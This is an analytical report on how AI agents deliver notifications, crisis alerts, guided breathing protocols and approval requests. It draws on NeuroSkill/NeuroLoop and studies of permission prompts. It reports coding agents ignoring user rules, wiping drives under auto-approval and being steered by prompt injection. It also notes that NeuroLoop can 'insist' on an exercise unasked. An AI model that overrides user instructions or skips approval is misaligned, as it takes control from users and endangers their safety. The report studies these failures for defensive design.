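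Shortened notifications can also mislead. Android cuts notification text to one line unless the developer uses a larger format. This can remove a condition that follows an instruction, just as stopping speech midway can, so the condition should come first here too.

When an agent discovers that it has sent a false notification, it can replace the text. This keeps the list tidy, and Android Developers recommend updating existing notifications to avoid flooding people. But someone who has already read the first version may never look at it again. If the error matters, the agent should send a new message that names the mistake, such as "Your heart rate was normal at 3 p.m. The earlier warning came from a loose sensor."

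Accurate notifications can also do harm. Lee and colleagues point to orthosomnia, anxiety that comes from obsessively monitoring one's own sleep. A correct message about another bad night might make the next one worse for a person who lies awake worrying about sleep.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

An agent can also notify someone other than its user. A false alert then gives the recipient private information, true or made up, and a missed alert may leave a person in danger without help. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, sends such alerts to the parents of teenage users and to people whom adult users have chosen.

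OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes how OpenAI alerts parents when a teenager may be in acute distress. A parent and a teenager first link their accounts. If automated systems detect signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If the reviewers find acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and push notification, unless they have opted out. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false because it considers this better than staying silent.

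OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a similar feature for adults in May. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated systems later detect a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then examine the case before any notification goes out. OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour.

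The notification gives only the general reason and encourages the contact to check in. It contains no details or transcripts of the chat. Either person can end the arrangement at any time. This standing permission is narrow because the user has agreed in advance to a particular recipient and subject, and a human checks each message.

Human review reduces false alerts, but it can't catch cases that the automated systems miss, because the reviewers never see them. Reviewing an alert within an hour is fast for a team that reads sensitive conversations, but it may be too slow in an emergency, so ChatGPT also directs people to crisis lines and emergency services.

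Outside tests suggest missed cases are a serious problem. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a US organisation that reviews media and technology for families, rated the teenage version of ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk". Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent account received an alert. Some conversations lasted up to an hour.

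In another part of the assessment, 450 test prompts produced two alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reported that psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of these prompts warranted a crisis resource. A prompt can warrant a helpline number without warranting a message to a parent, and several prompts in one conversation may need only one alert, so dividing two by 251 does not give ChatGPT's detection rate.

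The test with new accounts is easier to interpret. If each of the 12 conversations had an independent 22% chance of triggering an alert, the chance of getting none would be only about 5%. The true rate was therefore probably below 22%, unless the accounts shared a technical problem.

In response, OpenAI told reporters that it checks a parent's identity when someone asks to link two accounts, which can take several hours. It also objected that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched. It has committed to sending alerts within an hour once accounts are linked. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours. It also suspected that alerts depend partly on an account's conversation history, which would put new accounts at a disadvantage.

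The identity checks are useful because linking a teenager to the wrong adult could be dangerous. But a parent who has just set up the controls may think they already work. ChatGPT could avoid this by showing the parent and the teenager when the alerts become active.

Many people never set up crisis alerts. Teenagers without a linked parent account receive the other protections but no parental alerts, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*. The adult feature, Trusted Contact, is also easy to overlook. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account by phone and saw no mention of it. When she asked about it, ChatGPT replied that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact didn't yet work in voice mode, which people may well use to talk about a crisis.

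A personal agent that can send email or text messages could alert a relative too, but it has no trained reviewers. NeuroSkill reports that NeuroLoop's metrics include experimental scores for depression, anxiety and epilepsy risk. An agent that texted the user's mother about such a score could alarm her on almost no evidence. The agent should show the user the draft and ask before sending it, unless the user has already agreed to the recipient, the circumstances and the wording.

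## Guided protocols that run step by step

A guided protocol directs the user's breathing, posture or attention for several minutes, while a notification interrupts them only for a moment. A single tool call starts the whole sequence, so by the fifth instruction the user may no longer be in the state that prompted the call.

### A protocol runner as a small program

A protocol runner needs only a list and a loop. The list holds the steps. Each step has a text, a duration, a way to deliver the text and a label for the recording. One step of a breathing exercise might look like this (the field names are illustrative):

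```json
{ "text": "Hold", "seconds": 4, "deliver": ["notify", "say"], "label": "box breathing: hold" }
```

The loop works through the list:

```
for each step in the list:
    deliver the text
    save the label
    wait for the step's duration
```

This program doesn't check on the user. To let someone stop the exercise partway, a developer has to add a check before each step and a wait that ends as soon as they stop it. Without the interruptible wait, a user who stops during a five-minute step has to sit through the rest of it.

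### Box breathing from start to finish

*NeuroSkill Guided Protocols*, a file of exercises for Hermes Agent, describes box breathing as breathing in, holding, breathing out and holding again, for four counts each. The user repeats this for 4–8 cycles, which takes between 64 seconds and 2 minutes 8 seconds if a count lasts one second. But the file also gives a duration of 2–4 minutes, and filling four minutes takes 15 cycles. The exercise could therefore last from 64 seconds to four minutes, depending on which line the model follows.

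Eight cycles of a breathing exercise with four four-second phases take about two minutes. If each phase is a step with its own notification, the user would get 32 notifications in that time. Long spoken instructions can also use up most of a phase. "Now hold your breath for four counts" takes about three seconds to say at normal speed, which leaves one second of the phase.

If the user leaves to answer the door during the first "breathe in", the runner keeps giving spoken instructions and saves labels for breathing steps the user didn't do. NeuroSkill later searches these labels, so a conversation at the door could appear in the user's history as a breathing session.

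The user may feel dizzy during the first "hold". Hearing "breathe out" four seconds later helps, but another "hold" follows four seconds after that, and a user who trusts the voice may obey it. A runner can reduce this risk by opening with a line such as "Breathe normally if you feel unwell, and stop whenever you like." The line takes about five seconds, and the user can follow it even if every control fails.

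A user wearing headphones might be walking to the car by the time a guided exercise reaches the "breathe out" step. This is unlikely with NeuroLoop, which runs on a computer, but an agent on a phone could keep giving instructions as the user walks. If the headphones disconnect, the protocol runner should end the exercise rather than pause it, because a paused exercise could resume when the headphones reconnect while the user is driving.

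Saying "stop" during the second "hold" works only if the system has a microphone, speech recognition and a way to pass the command to the runner. A key or a large button on the screen is more reliable.

After the last cycle, the Hermes file has the agent read the headset again and save a label that begins "post-protocol". The agent should save the label only if the user confirms that they finished.

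### How to stop a protocol in NeuroLoop

NeuroLoop has no documented stop command, but its harness can evidently stop a running tool. According to NeuroSkill, the tool that fetches web pages responds to a cancellation signal from its caller. The documentation doesn't mention whether `run_protocol` responds to the same signal. A developer can find out by starting a protocol with one long step and cancelling it.

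Other frameworks document cancellation better. The Agent Development Kit (ADK) guide *Cancel agent runs* explains how a program can cancel a run at any point, including while a tool is working. Events already saved in the session remain there. This would suit a guided protocol, because the record would show which instructions the user had received before stopping.

Even if cancellation works, the current sentence may play to the end, because NeuroSkill has no documented way to stop `say`. One-word instructions keep this delay short.

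### What 200 steps of five minutes allow

NeuroLoop limits a protocol to 200 steps of at most five minutes each:

200 × 5 minutes = 1,000 minutes = 16 hours and 40 minutes

NeuroSkill lists these caps under "bounded resources", next to a 512 KB limit on the agent's memory file. They prevent a faulty protocol from running forever but do little to prevent harm. A protocol with one five-minute breath-hold step would satisfy both caps. So would one with 200 one-second steps, which could send 200 notifications in 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

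The caps also don't suit some harmless exercises. A 20-minute nap has to be split into at least four steps, so a runner that sends a notification at every step would interrupt the sleeper three times.

Limits that depend on the instruction would protect users better. *NeuroSkill Guided Protocols* partly provides such limits with a guideline of 2–4 seconds for a breath hold. But its own 4-7-8 exercise has a hold of seven counts, and the guideline is only text for the model to read.

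### Exercises matched to headset scores

NeuroLoop's repertoire directs the agent to choose an exercise by the user's most prominent headset score. Most of the exercises are mild, such as stretching the neck, drinking water or looking away from the screen. NeuroSkill also includes several that are more demanding:

| Exercise | Scores that suggest it | What the user does | Warning in the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
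| Wim Hof breathwork | Near-zero engagement, very low wakefulness | 30 deep breaths, then a breath hold | Epilepsy risk score above 30, or heart concerns |
| Kapalabhati | Low engagement, low wakefulness | 20–30 rapid, forceful exhalations | None |
| Emotional discharge | High "bipolar index", agitation | 30 seconds of vigorous breathing, then stillness | None |
| Cold exposure | Low wakefulness | Cold water on the face or wrists for 20–30 seconds | None |
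| Gamma entrainment | "Schizophrenia index" above 30 | Humming at 40 Hz or an audiovisual cue, for 3–5 minutes | None |

Some exercises that need warnings don't have them. Kapalabhati and emotional discharge also involve forceful breathing, and a 40 Hz light cue needs a warning because flickering light can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. The scores are also a poor reason to choose these exercises, since someone with very low wakefulness may just need sleep.

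Some of the project's pairings of exercise and user state contradict each other. The repertoire includes box breathing to calm a stressed user and a "4-Count Energising Breath" to wake up a sluggish one. Both consist of breathing in, holding, breathing out and holding again for four counts each, so at one second per count they are the same exercise.

Another exercise seems to work backwards. It is for users with negative frontal alpha asymmetry, which NeuroSkill's *Metrics & Indices Reference* defines as:

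asymmetry = ln(alpha power on the right) − ln(alpha power on the left)

The exercise combines positive imagery with squeezing the left hand, and its stated aim is to increase alpha on the left. If it succeeded, it would worsen the reading it is supposed to correct, because more alpha on the left lowers the score. For example, if both sides start equal, a 20% increase on the left changes the score from 0 to −0.18.

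The headset is also a poor measure of whether an exercise worked. NeuroSkill calculates relaxation as alpha power divided by the sum of beta and theta power, and alpha usually rises when people close their eyes. If all three start at 4, the ratio is 4 / 8, or 0.5. If closing the eyes doubles alpha, the ratio becomes 8 / 8, or 1, even if the user worries the whole time. A fairer test would compare the exercise to sitting quietly with closed eyes for the same time.

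### What breathing and meditation exercises can do to people

Slow breathing without long holds is safe for most people. Fast, deep breathing is riskier because it removes carbon dioxide from the blood faster than the body produces it. This narrows the arteries in the brain and can cause dizziness, tingling or fainting. It also weakens the urge to breathe, which depends mainly on carbon dioxide. Someone who then holds their breath can pass out from lack of oxygen before they feel any need for air.

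Fainting during a breath-holding exercise can be fatal in water. *Fatal and Nonfatal Drowning Outcomes Related to Dangerous Underwater Breath-Holding Behaviors* (Boyd and colleagues, 2015) identified 16 cases in New York State between 1988 and 2011, four of them fatal. These cases don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many people did the same thing without harm. A person who faints on a sofa will usually start breathing again and recover. An agent that offers such an exercise should therefore at least ask whether the user is sitting or lying down, away from water and not driving.

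The headset can't make breath-holding safe. It estimates blood oxygen with a light sensor on the forehead, but NeuroSkill warns against using this estimate for clinical decisions because movement, skin tone and poor contact all affect it.

Hyperventilating carries a further risk for people with epilepsy. Doctors often ask patients to do it for about three minutes during an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, because it can provoke abnormal activity and sometimes a seizure. Trained staff are present during the test, but someone following spoken instructions from a laptop may be alone.

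Meditation can also have adverse effects. *Adverse Events in Meditation Practices and Meditation-Based Therapies* (Farias and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 83 studies with 6,703 participants and estimated that 8.3% had an adverse event, most often anxiety or depression. The estimate was much lower in experiments (3.7%) than in observational studies (33.2%).

The reported rate of bad effects also depends on how carefully researchers ask. In *Defining and Measuring Meditation-Related Adverse Effects in Mindfulness-Based Programs* (2021), Britton and colleagues interviewed 96 people who had taken eight-week courses. They found that 58% had at least one unpleasant effect from meditating, 37% had an effect that interfered with their daily functioning, and 6–14% had lasting bad effects.

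A five-minute exercise is much shorter than an eight-week course, so these figures probably overstate the risk for most users of a guided protocol. But NeuroLoop also offers exercises for people in distress, including a slow body scan for dissociation and trauma and an exercise in which the user recalls distressing events while stroking their face and arms. A therapist guiding such an exercise can see when someone starts to panic and adjust the exercise, but a protocol runner just delivers the next step.

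### Why a low epilepsy score is no proof of safety

A contraindication is a condition that makes a treatment or an exercise inadvisable for a particular person. The Wim Hof exercise has three versions of its warning:

| Where the warning appears | Who should not do the exercise |
|---|---|
| One version of NeuroLoop's repertoire | People with an epilepsy risk score above 30 or cardiovascular concerns |
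| Another version of the repertoire | People with known seizure disorders or cardiovascular concerns |
| *NeuroSkill Guided Protocols* | People with an epilepsy risk score above 30, known cardiac conditions or a pregnancy |

The difference matters for someone who has epilepsy but scores 12. Under the NeuroSkill version that mentions known seizure disorders, the agent shouldn't offer the exercise. Under the other two versions, the score gives the agent no reason to withhold the exercise. The Hermes file at least applies its warning to all breathwork that resembles hyperventilation, and it is the only one that mentions pregnancy.

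It is also unclear what the score measures. NeuroSkill's metrics reference gives formulas for dozens of scores but none for epilepsy risk. Its sources include a review of high-frequency oscillations in planning epilepsy surgery. Researchers usually define these oscillations as brain activity above 80 Hz. If the score relies on them, NeuroSkill's default filter would remove them, because it removes everything above 50 or 60 Hz.

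The score may also be missing. NeuroSkill has another list of scores that contains headache and migraine indices but no epilepsy risk. A model might treat a missing score as no risk. A simple check in code could have the same effect, because NeuroLoop uses JavaScript, where testing whether a missing value is above 30 returns false.

Even hospital recordings often fail to show epilepsy. *EpiScalp*, a study of patients who had a routine EEG after a first seizure-like event, estimates that the test detects epilepsy-related abnormalities in 29–55% of people with epilepsy. The headset in NeuroSkill's reference is unlikely to do better, because it has four electrodes and a hospital typically uses about 20.

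Cheap headsets may still prove useful. *Affordable EEG, Actionable Insights* (2025) cites early studies suggesting that even a single-channel headset can pick up signs of abnormal brain activity. Showing that a score below 30 makes hyperventilation safe would be much harder.

Software that analyses hospital recordings also gets far more scrutiny. NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England, assessed five such programs in *Software with artificial intelligence (AI)-derived algorithms to help interpret electroencephalograms* (2026), a consultation document. All five help healthcare professionals interpret recordings, whereas in NeuroLoop the score goes to a language model that can start the exercise.

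A better method is to ask the user directly about seizures, heart conditions, pregnancy and fainting, and to ask again from time to time because the answers can change. Someone with undiagnosed epilepsy would still answer no, so an agent that can't get medical advice for the user should leave out forceful breathing. If developers keep the score, they could rule out an exercise when the score is high, but they should never allow one because it is low. Most high scores would probably be false alarms, but these would do little harm if the user got a slow breathing exercise instead.

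### What the NeuroSkill paper evaluates

Kosmyna and Hauptmann's screenshots of a complete protocol show that the parts work together. The paper reports no user study, so it can't show whether the exercises help or harm people, whether the agent chooses suitable ones, or whether users can stop them.

The paper's limitations section covers noisy recordings, misplaced electrodes, the model's limited context and misuse of the data, but not injuries or distress from an exercise. The conclusion mentions that such systems could contribute to social isolation and depression.

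Kosmyna and Hauptmann also give an example of when not to offer an exercise. A traveller stuck at Boston's airport is about to miss a family celebration, and advice to take a deep breath could make them angrier. They might prefer an agent that offers to be available. But for demonstration purposes, the current instruction files always try to guide users to some action when they mention how they feel, so the demonstration version would probably give the traveller the advice that the paper warns against.

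In their ethics statement, Kosmyna and Hauptmann promise comprehensive safety studies before any clinical or commercial deployment. Anyone can already install the system, so users may try the exercises before those studies are done. Kosmyna and Hauptmann also suggest that future versions could let the harness design protocols itself, which would make exercises harder to review in advance.

### Wellness product or medical device

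In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Under *General Wellness: Policy for Low Risk Devices*, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not enforce its device requirements for many simpler products. To qualify, a product must have only a general wellness purpose and pose a low risk to users' safety. An app that offers breathing exercises for relaxation can qualify, but not if it claims to treat an anxiety disorder.

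NeuroLoop's box breathing would fit the wellness category if the agent offered it to help someone relax. An exercise for people with a high "schizophrenia index" is harder to fit there, because the trigger names a disease. The other version of the repertoire is closer to a wellness product because it doesn't use the schizophrenia, bipolar or depression scores, but it still matches exercises to headache and migraine scores. Forceful breathing followed by a breath hold may also fail the low-risk condition, whatever the developer claims.

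NeuroSkill labels its metrics "research use only" and forbids their use for diagnosis or treatment. This warning is honest and useful, but it doesn't settle the legal question, because the FDA can also infer a product's purpose from its design and the developer's other statements. In their ethics statement, however, Kosmyna and Hauptmann describe the primary purpose as improving health outcomes and give the treatment of disorders as an example.

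It is unclear how the FDA would treat a free, open-source project that users can modify. The agency would probably give less leeway to developers who add guided exercises to a commercial agent. Users can still faint during an exercise that is labeled as wellness.

### The developers' case

Kosmyna and Hauptmann argue that people should benefit from their own brain data instead of leaving it to large companies. They want users to run the system by their own choice and to be able to delete their data or switch the agent off at any time. They also oppose using the system on others. In their example of an overworked student, they reject parental controls because these would deprive the student of autonomy.

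This is an attractive position, and publishing the files makes it more credible. Anyone can read the repertoire and find problems such as the left-hand exercise, which would be much harder with a closed wellness app. But control over the software does not guarantee control over an exercise in progress. The ethics statement promises that users can revoke consent at any time, which requires a documented stop command. That promise is also hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that NeuroLoop can "insist" on a protocol.

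Users also can't easily check what the software infers from their brain signals. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) note that consumer headsets give only rough estimates of states such as stress, and that muscle movements and outside noise easily disrupt the readings. They argue that AI systems that interpret brain signals should have duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality to the user, like those of a doctor or lawyer. Under a duty of care, a developer would struggle to defend a breathing exercise that the software chose using an unvalidated score.

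The privacy argument is stronger because the whole system can run offline, but users should check which model it is using. If they haven't chosen one, NeuroLoop looks for a saved key to a commercial provider before it tries a local model. Someone who added such a key for another task could unintentionally send their headset readings to a company's servers.

The case is most persuasive for people who can't easily ask for help. Kosmyna and Hauptmann discuss people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually takes away movement and speech, and the 25–30% of autistic people who speak very little. An agent could carry out protocols for someone with ALS under rules the person wrote in advance. If the agent waited for a typed or spoken request, that person might get no help at all.

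A person who can't ask for an exercise may also be unable to say "stop". ALS can also weaken the breathing muscles, so even a short breath hold may be unsafe. A doctor who knows the patient should approve each exercise, and the tool running it needs to accept a stop signal that the patient can still give.

NeuroSkill already detects blinks, which many people with ALS remain able to control for a long time. A developer could use several quick blinks as a stop signal and test it with each user before the first exercise. Ordinary blinking would sometimes end an exercise by mistake, but restarting a breathing exercise is much easier than enduring one that won't stop.

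## Asking the user before the action

In an approval request, the harness holds back a tool call, shows it to the user and waits for an answer. This happens before the action, whereas a stop signal ends an exercise that has already begun. MCP recommends asking for approval but doesn't specify how, so each developer decides what the user sees, which answers are possible and how long an answer applies.

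### Six design choices

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 agent products for coding, computer use and business. Fifteen of them ask the user to approve actions while the agent is running, and the paper describes these requests along six dimensions. The last column of the table below applies each dimension to a hypothetical speech tool.

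| Dimension | Choices in the survey | Example for speech |
|---|---|---|
| Object: what the user approves | A command, a batch, a plan, a change to a file, a wider permission | One sentence, or a whole breathing exercise |
| Granularity: how much one answer covers | One command, one tool, one plan, a session | This announcement, or all of them until midnight |
| Trigger: when the harness asks | Always, for risky actions, for listed patterns, when the agent is unsure | Only if other rooms will hear the speech |
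| Options: what the user can answer | Yes or no, "remember my answer", edit first, add a comment | "Yes, but leave out the clinic's name" |
| Fatigue mitigation: how the harness asks less often | "Always allow", free rein inside a sandbox, one approval per plan, no requests at all | One question a day about all reminders |
| Information: what the request shows | Only the question, the raw command, the reason for concern, a preview | The text, the room and the volume |

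LangChain, a framework for building agents, lets the user edit a tool call's arguments before approving it. This option suits speech unusually well because almost anyone can remove a name from a sentence, whereas few people can correct a shell command.

A sandbox, an area where an agent can act without affecting anything outside, is harder to copy. According to Anthropic figures that Wang and colleagues cite, automatically approving sandboxed actions cut the number of approval requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by 84%. Sound has no sandbox, and the nearest equivalent is probably the screen. A harness could let the agent write there freely and ask only before using the loudspeaker.

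Wang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model would still need to ask the user, because its prompt leaves out some of what matters. This is convincing for speech, since the model can't see the room. But the user may not see it either, and someone who approves a living room announcement from the office is also guessing about what is happening there.

### From "allow once" to "allow always"

The Agent Client Protocol, a standard that connects agents to code editors and similar programs, defines the exchange in detail. It uses "agent" to mean the whole program, including the harness, and "client" to mean the program the user looks at.

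Suppose the agent wants to read out "Your tea is ready". It sends the client a description of the call and a list of options, each with an identifier, a label and one of four kinds:

| Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `allow_once` | Allow this call only |
| `allow_always` | Allow it and remember the choice |
| `reject_once` | Refuse this call only |
| `reject_always` | Refuse it and remember the choice |

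The client shows the options and returns the identifier of the one the user picks. If the user cancels the whole turn before picking one, the client must return "cancelled". The agent shouldn't treat an answer it doesn't recognise as approval. The client may also answer automatically, based on the user's settings, so a positive answer doesn't prove that anyone saw the request.

With `allow_once`, the user gives fresh approval each time, whereas `allow_always` creates a standing permission. The agent stores the decision, chooses what it covers and how long it lasts, and stops asking. Options labelled "Always allow this sentence" and "Always allow speech" can both be of the `allow_always` kind. A user who picks "Always allow speech" with only a message about tea in mind has also allowed the agent to read out a bank balance next month.

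The protocol has sensible rules against this. The label should state what the decision covers, and the agent shouldn't apply the decision more widely. The agent should ask again if the command or its target changes, so approval for the kitchen loudspeaker shouldn't cover the one in the guest room. The client should describe the call using its kind, locations and content, and mark the title as text written by the agent. However, "locations" means file paths, and a speech call has none. A developer would have to put the room and volume into the content for the user to see them.

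The rules for permission requests set no deadline for an answer. A request to announce dinner could wait on someone's phone for 40 minutes, and if they approved it then, the announcement would play after the food was cold. A harness for speech should give each request an expiry time and cancel the tool call if the user hasn't answered by then.

Standing permissions also pile up. Every "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and hardly anything narrows it again, which Wang and colleagues call "scope creep". They name only two products that support any narrowing, Cursor and OpenClaw, and found none that shows users how far their permissions have grown during a session. For speech, "allow until tonight" would be a better default than "always". A list of current permissions, with the date the agent last used each one, would help people notice the ones they had forgotten.

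### Approval fatigue

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about coding agents that misused files. In 158 of them, the agent had done confirmed harm, such as wiping a drive. The others described attacks or weaknesses.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, actions were approved automatically, for example because the user had switched on "YOLO mode", which allows every action without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't give the user enough information. Some reports belong to both groups.

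The first problem with approval requests is approval fatigue, where people receive so many requests that they stop reading them. A coding session can produce hundreds. The second problem is that even a careful reader may not be able to tell what they are approving. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains. In another case, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked to run a long line of code that replaced one word in a file. It also offered not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that can edit many other files.

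These counts don't show how often approval fails, because nobody files a report when an approval request works and the user says no. The counts also concern files, and some of the findings apply to speech better than others.

Approval fatigue should also occur with these tools, since it depends on how many requests people get and how often the answer is an obvious yes. But it would build more slowly with an agent that speaks ten times a day than with one that runs hundreds of commands. A request to speak can show the complete text, while a command to run a script doesn't show what the script contains. However, the user can't see who is in the room. A request to run "box breathing" has the same weakness as a request to run `setup.py`, because the name doesn't show the steps.

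The remedy that Zhong and colleagues propose is the least applicable to speech. Their file system, YoloFS, sets the agent's changes aside so the user can review them together at the end instead of being asked about each one. On 112 routine tasks, this reduced the number of times the user had to step in, and agents succeeded as often as before. The approach works because file changes can wait for review. YoloFS still asks before any access that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. A spoken sentence can't be undone either, so the harness should ask before the agent speaks.

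### Four approval screens compared

Better approval requests can help people refuse the right actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, with 20 people per screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, making 960 decisions in total. Six of the requests were harmless and six broke a restriction the user had set.

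In one scenario, the user lets the agent send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but a few steps earlier the agent had filled the file with raw invoice data.

The simplest screen showed a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments. The third added the user's original restriction and a chronological log of all the agent's steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them with a sentence above the buttons explaining that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

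| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Connected consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With the simplest screen, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests, even though half of all requests were unsafe and they had nothing else to do. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. It is uncertain whether connecting those facts helped further. After adjustment, the last screen had 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the one before it, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, the two screens did equally badly, with 7 unsafe approvals out of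 30 each.

Better screens also lead people to refuse more harmless requests and take longer to decide. Suppose that 5 of 100 requests are unsafe and people behave as they did in the study. With the short description, they would approve about 2.8 unsafe requests, refuse 8 harmless ones and spend about 27 minutes deciding. With the connected consequence, they would approve 1.2 unsafe requests, refuse 13 harmless ones and spend about 55 minutes. The figures would probably be worse in real use, because people who rarely see a bad request pay less attention. Hossain and colleagues expect this habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

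The same problem exists for speech. A user tells the agent to keep health matters on the phone. A day later the agent asks, "Read today's summary aloud in the kitchen?" without mentioning that the summary includes a message from the clinic. A request in the style of the fourth screen would quote the user's instruction and add, "This summary includes a message from the clinic. The kitchen speaker will read it aloud."

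### When the question is also an interruption

Reading a permission request takes about half a minute, far longer than hearing a spoken message such as "Your tea is ready". If the user is away from the app, the harness has to send a notification to ask permission to send one.

An agent can avoid this problem by asking while the user is already paying attention. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents look for unclear points and settle them before a task begins. When someone asks for a reminder about the tea, the agent can reply, "Shall I say it aloud in the kitchen?" A yes is technically a standing permission, but little can go wrong because it covers only one message, in one room, within the next few minutes.

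Asking first is harder for unrequested messages, because the user hasn't set a task. The harness could ask about kinds of message during a quiet moment, using real examples. "Last week I would have told you these three things. Which of them would you have wanted to hear aloud?" is easier to answer than an abstract question about proactive alerts. It also lets the user see whether any of the messages were wrong.

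A harness can also ask less often by predicting the user's answers. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a language model predicted users' decisions about permissions with 85.1% accuracy. That is accurate enough to draft a list of settings for the user to correct. If a harness acted on the predictions alone, it would get about three in 20 decisions wrong, and it would lack the user's consent even when it predicted correctly.

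### Asking someone who is tired or upset

Nous Research requires the agent to "always ask before starting" an exercise. But under the Hermes Agent skill, the agent suggests many of the exercises when the headset's scores indicate drowsiness or stress. If the scores are right, the agent is asking people when they are least able to consider the question. A tired person may say yes to end the conversation, and a distressed one may accept anything that might bring relief. Hossain and colleagues didn't examine how tiredness or distress affects approval, so their error rates may be too low for such users.

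The skill's sample request is fairly good. It includes the exercise's name and length (90 seconds) and mentions counting and breathing, but leaves out how to stop. Its claim that the exercise will "suppress theta and lift beta" also sounds much more certain than the headset's experimental scores justify. A fairer version would be: "You may be getting tired, though the headset could be wrong. Would you like a 90-second counting exercise? You can stop at any time by pressing a key."

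NeuroLoop has a looser rule. Kosmyna and Hauptmann write that it waits for the user to confirm a protocol, "or it can insist on it, depending on the severity of the prompt". "Severity" presumably refers to how serious the user's message sounds. It is unclear whether "insist" means NeuroLoop asks again or starts without an answer. They also describe protocols as responses to "explicit or implicit requests", so a remark like "I feel sad" might count as a request.

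Repeating a warning after one dismissal is reasonable when someone is in danger, such as a user who seems to be falling asleep and is about to drive. Repeatedly suggesting an exercise is harder to justify, because it makes physical demands and a warning takes only a few seconds. A rule that increases pressure as distress rises presses people most when they find it hardest to refuse. Asking again could also anger someone who has already declined, like the traveller stuck at the airport.

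While rested and calm, the user could choose in advance which exercises the agent may offer when they are tired or upset, and which it may never offer then. In a difficult moment, the agent would then only need to ask a small question about an exercise the user already knows. Silence should count as no. The agent should also accept any refusal, however drowsy or distressed the user is, because missing one exercise is a smaller mistake than acting on an unreliable yes and starting something that could harm them.

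### One approval for many steps

Asking the user before every step of an exercise would be impractical. An eight-cycle box breathing exercise has 32 steps and lasts about two minutes. People needed 16.3 seconds for the simplest screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, and at that rate approving every step would take almost nine minutes.

Coding agents have a similar problem with long tasks. Devin, one of the products in Wang and colleagues' survey, asks the user to approve a plan at the start and to review the finished change before it takes effect. Approval at the start also suits a guided protocol, but a review at the end comes too late because the user has already done the steps, such as holding their breath. A protocol therefore needs one approval at the start and a way to stop at every step.

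The approval should also apply to the actual steps. In NeuroLoop, the model writes these from a short description, so the harness could proceed in this order:

1. The model writes the full list of steps.
2. The harness saves the list and stops the model from changing it.
3. The screen shows the total time, the steps and anything demanding, such as a breath hold.
4. The user agrees, and the protocol runner delivers exactly the saved list.

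If the model later wants a longer hold, the harness has to ask again, as the Agent Client Protocol recommends for a changed command.

The program running the exercise can continue through gentle steps unless the user stops it. Before a demanding step, it could wait for a key press and end the exercise if none comes. This spoils the calm a little, but the voice won't keep instructing someone who has fainted or left the room.

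### Rules that exist only in the prompt

Nous Research's rule is a sentence in a skill file, and no code in the skill enforces it. Wang and colleagues call this "LLM self-compliance" and compare it to asking the agent to promise to behave. They found it in 5 of the 14 products that let people write rules for an agent.

Such promises fail in two ways. In 56 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent didn't follow the user's instructions. In 38 cases, the model ignored them. One agent wrote that it tends to "skip the step of checking the rules" when it is busy solving a problem. In 28 cases, the instructions were no longer in the model's context, because the harness replaces older text with a summary during long sessions. The summary might keep "the user enjoys breathing exercises" and lose "always ask first".

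Newer models may ignore fewer instructions than the models in the reports did, but no model can follow a rule that is no longer in its context. An outsider can also override a rule by planting text for the model to read. This is called prompt injection, and it played a part in 21 of the reports.

A rule in code avoids these failures. In Agno, a framework for building agents, a developer can mark a tool with one setting:

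```python
@tool(requires_confirmation=True)
```

When the model calls a tool that requires confirmation, the run pauses. In the example from Agno's *User Confirmation*, the program prints the tool's name and arguments, asks "Confirm? (y/n)" and confirms the call only if the user answers "y". Because the program does the asking, the user still gets to decide even if the model fails to follow an instruction to ask first.

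This method has gaps. Agno uses a database to let a program continue a paused run later, so the user could answer long after the question has stopped being relevant. Confirmation in code also applies only to tool calls, so no tool setting would stop a Hermes Agent model from starting a breathing exercise by typing "breathe in for four counts" in its reply. This does little harm in a text chat, where the user reads at their own pace, but if the harness reads every reply aloud, the user is led through an exercise that nobody approved.

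### The browser's rule for speech

Web browsers have a form of approval for speech that software can check without asking the user. In Chrome, a page can't speak until the user has interacted with it, which puts the page in a state called user activation.

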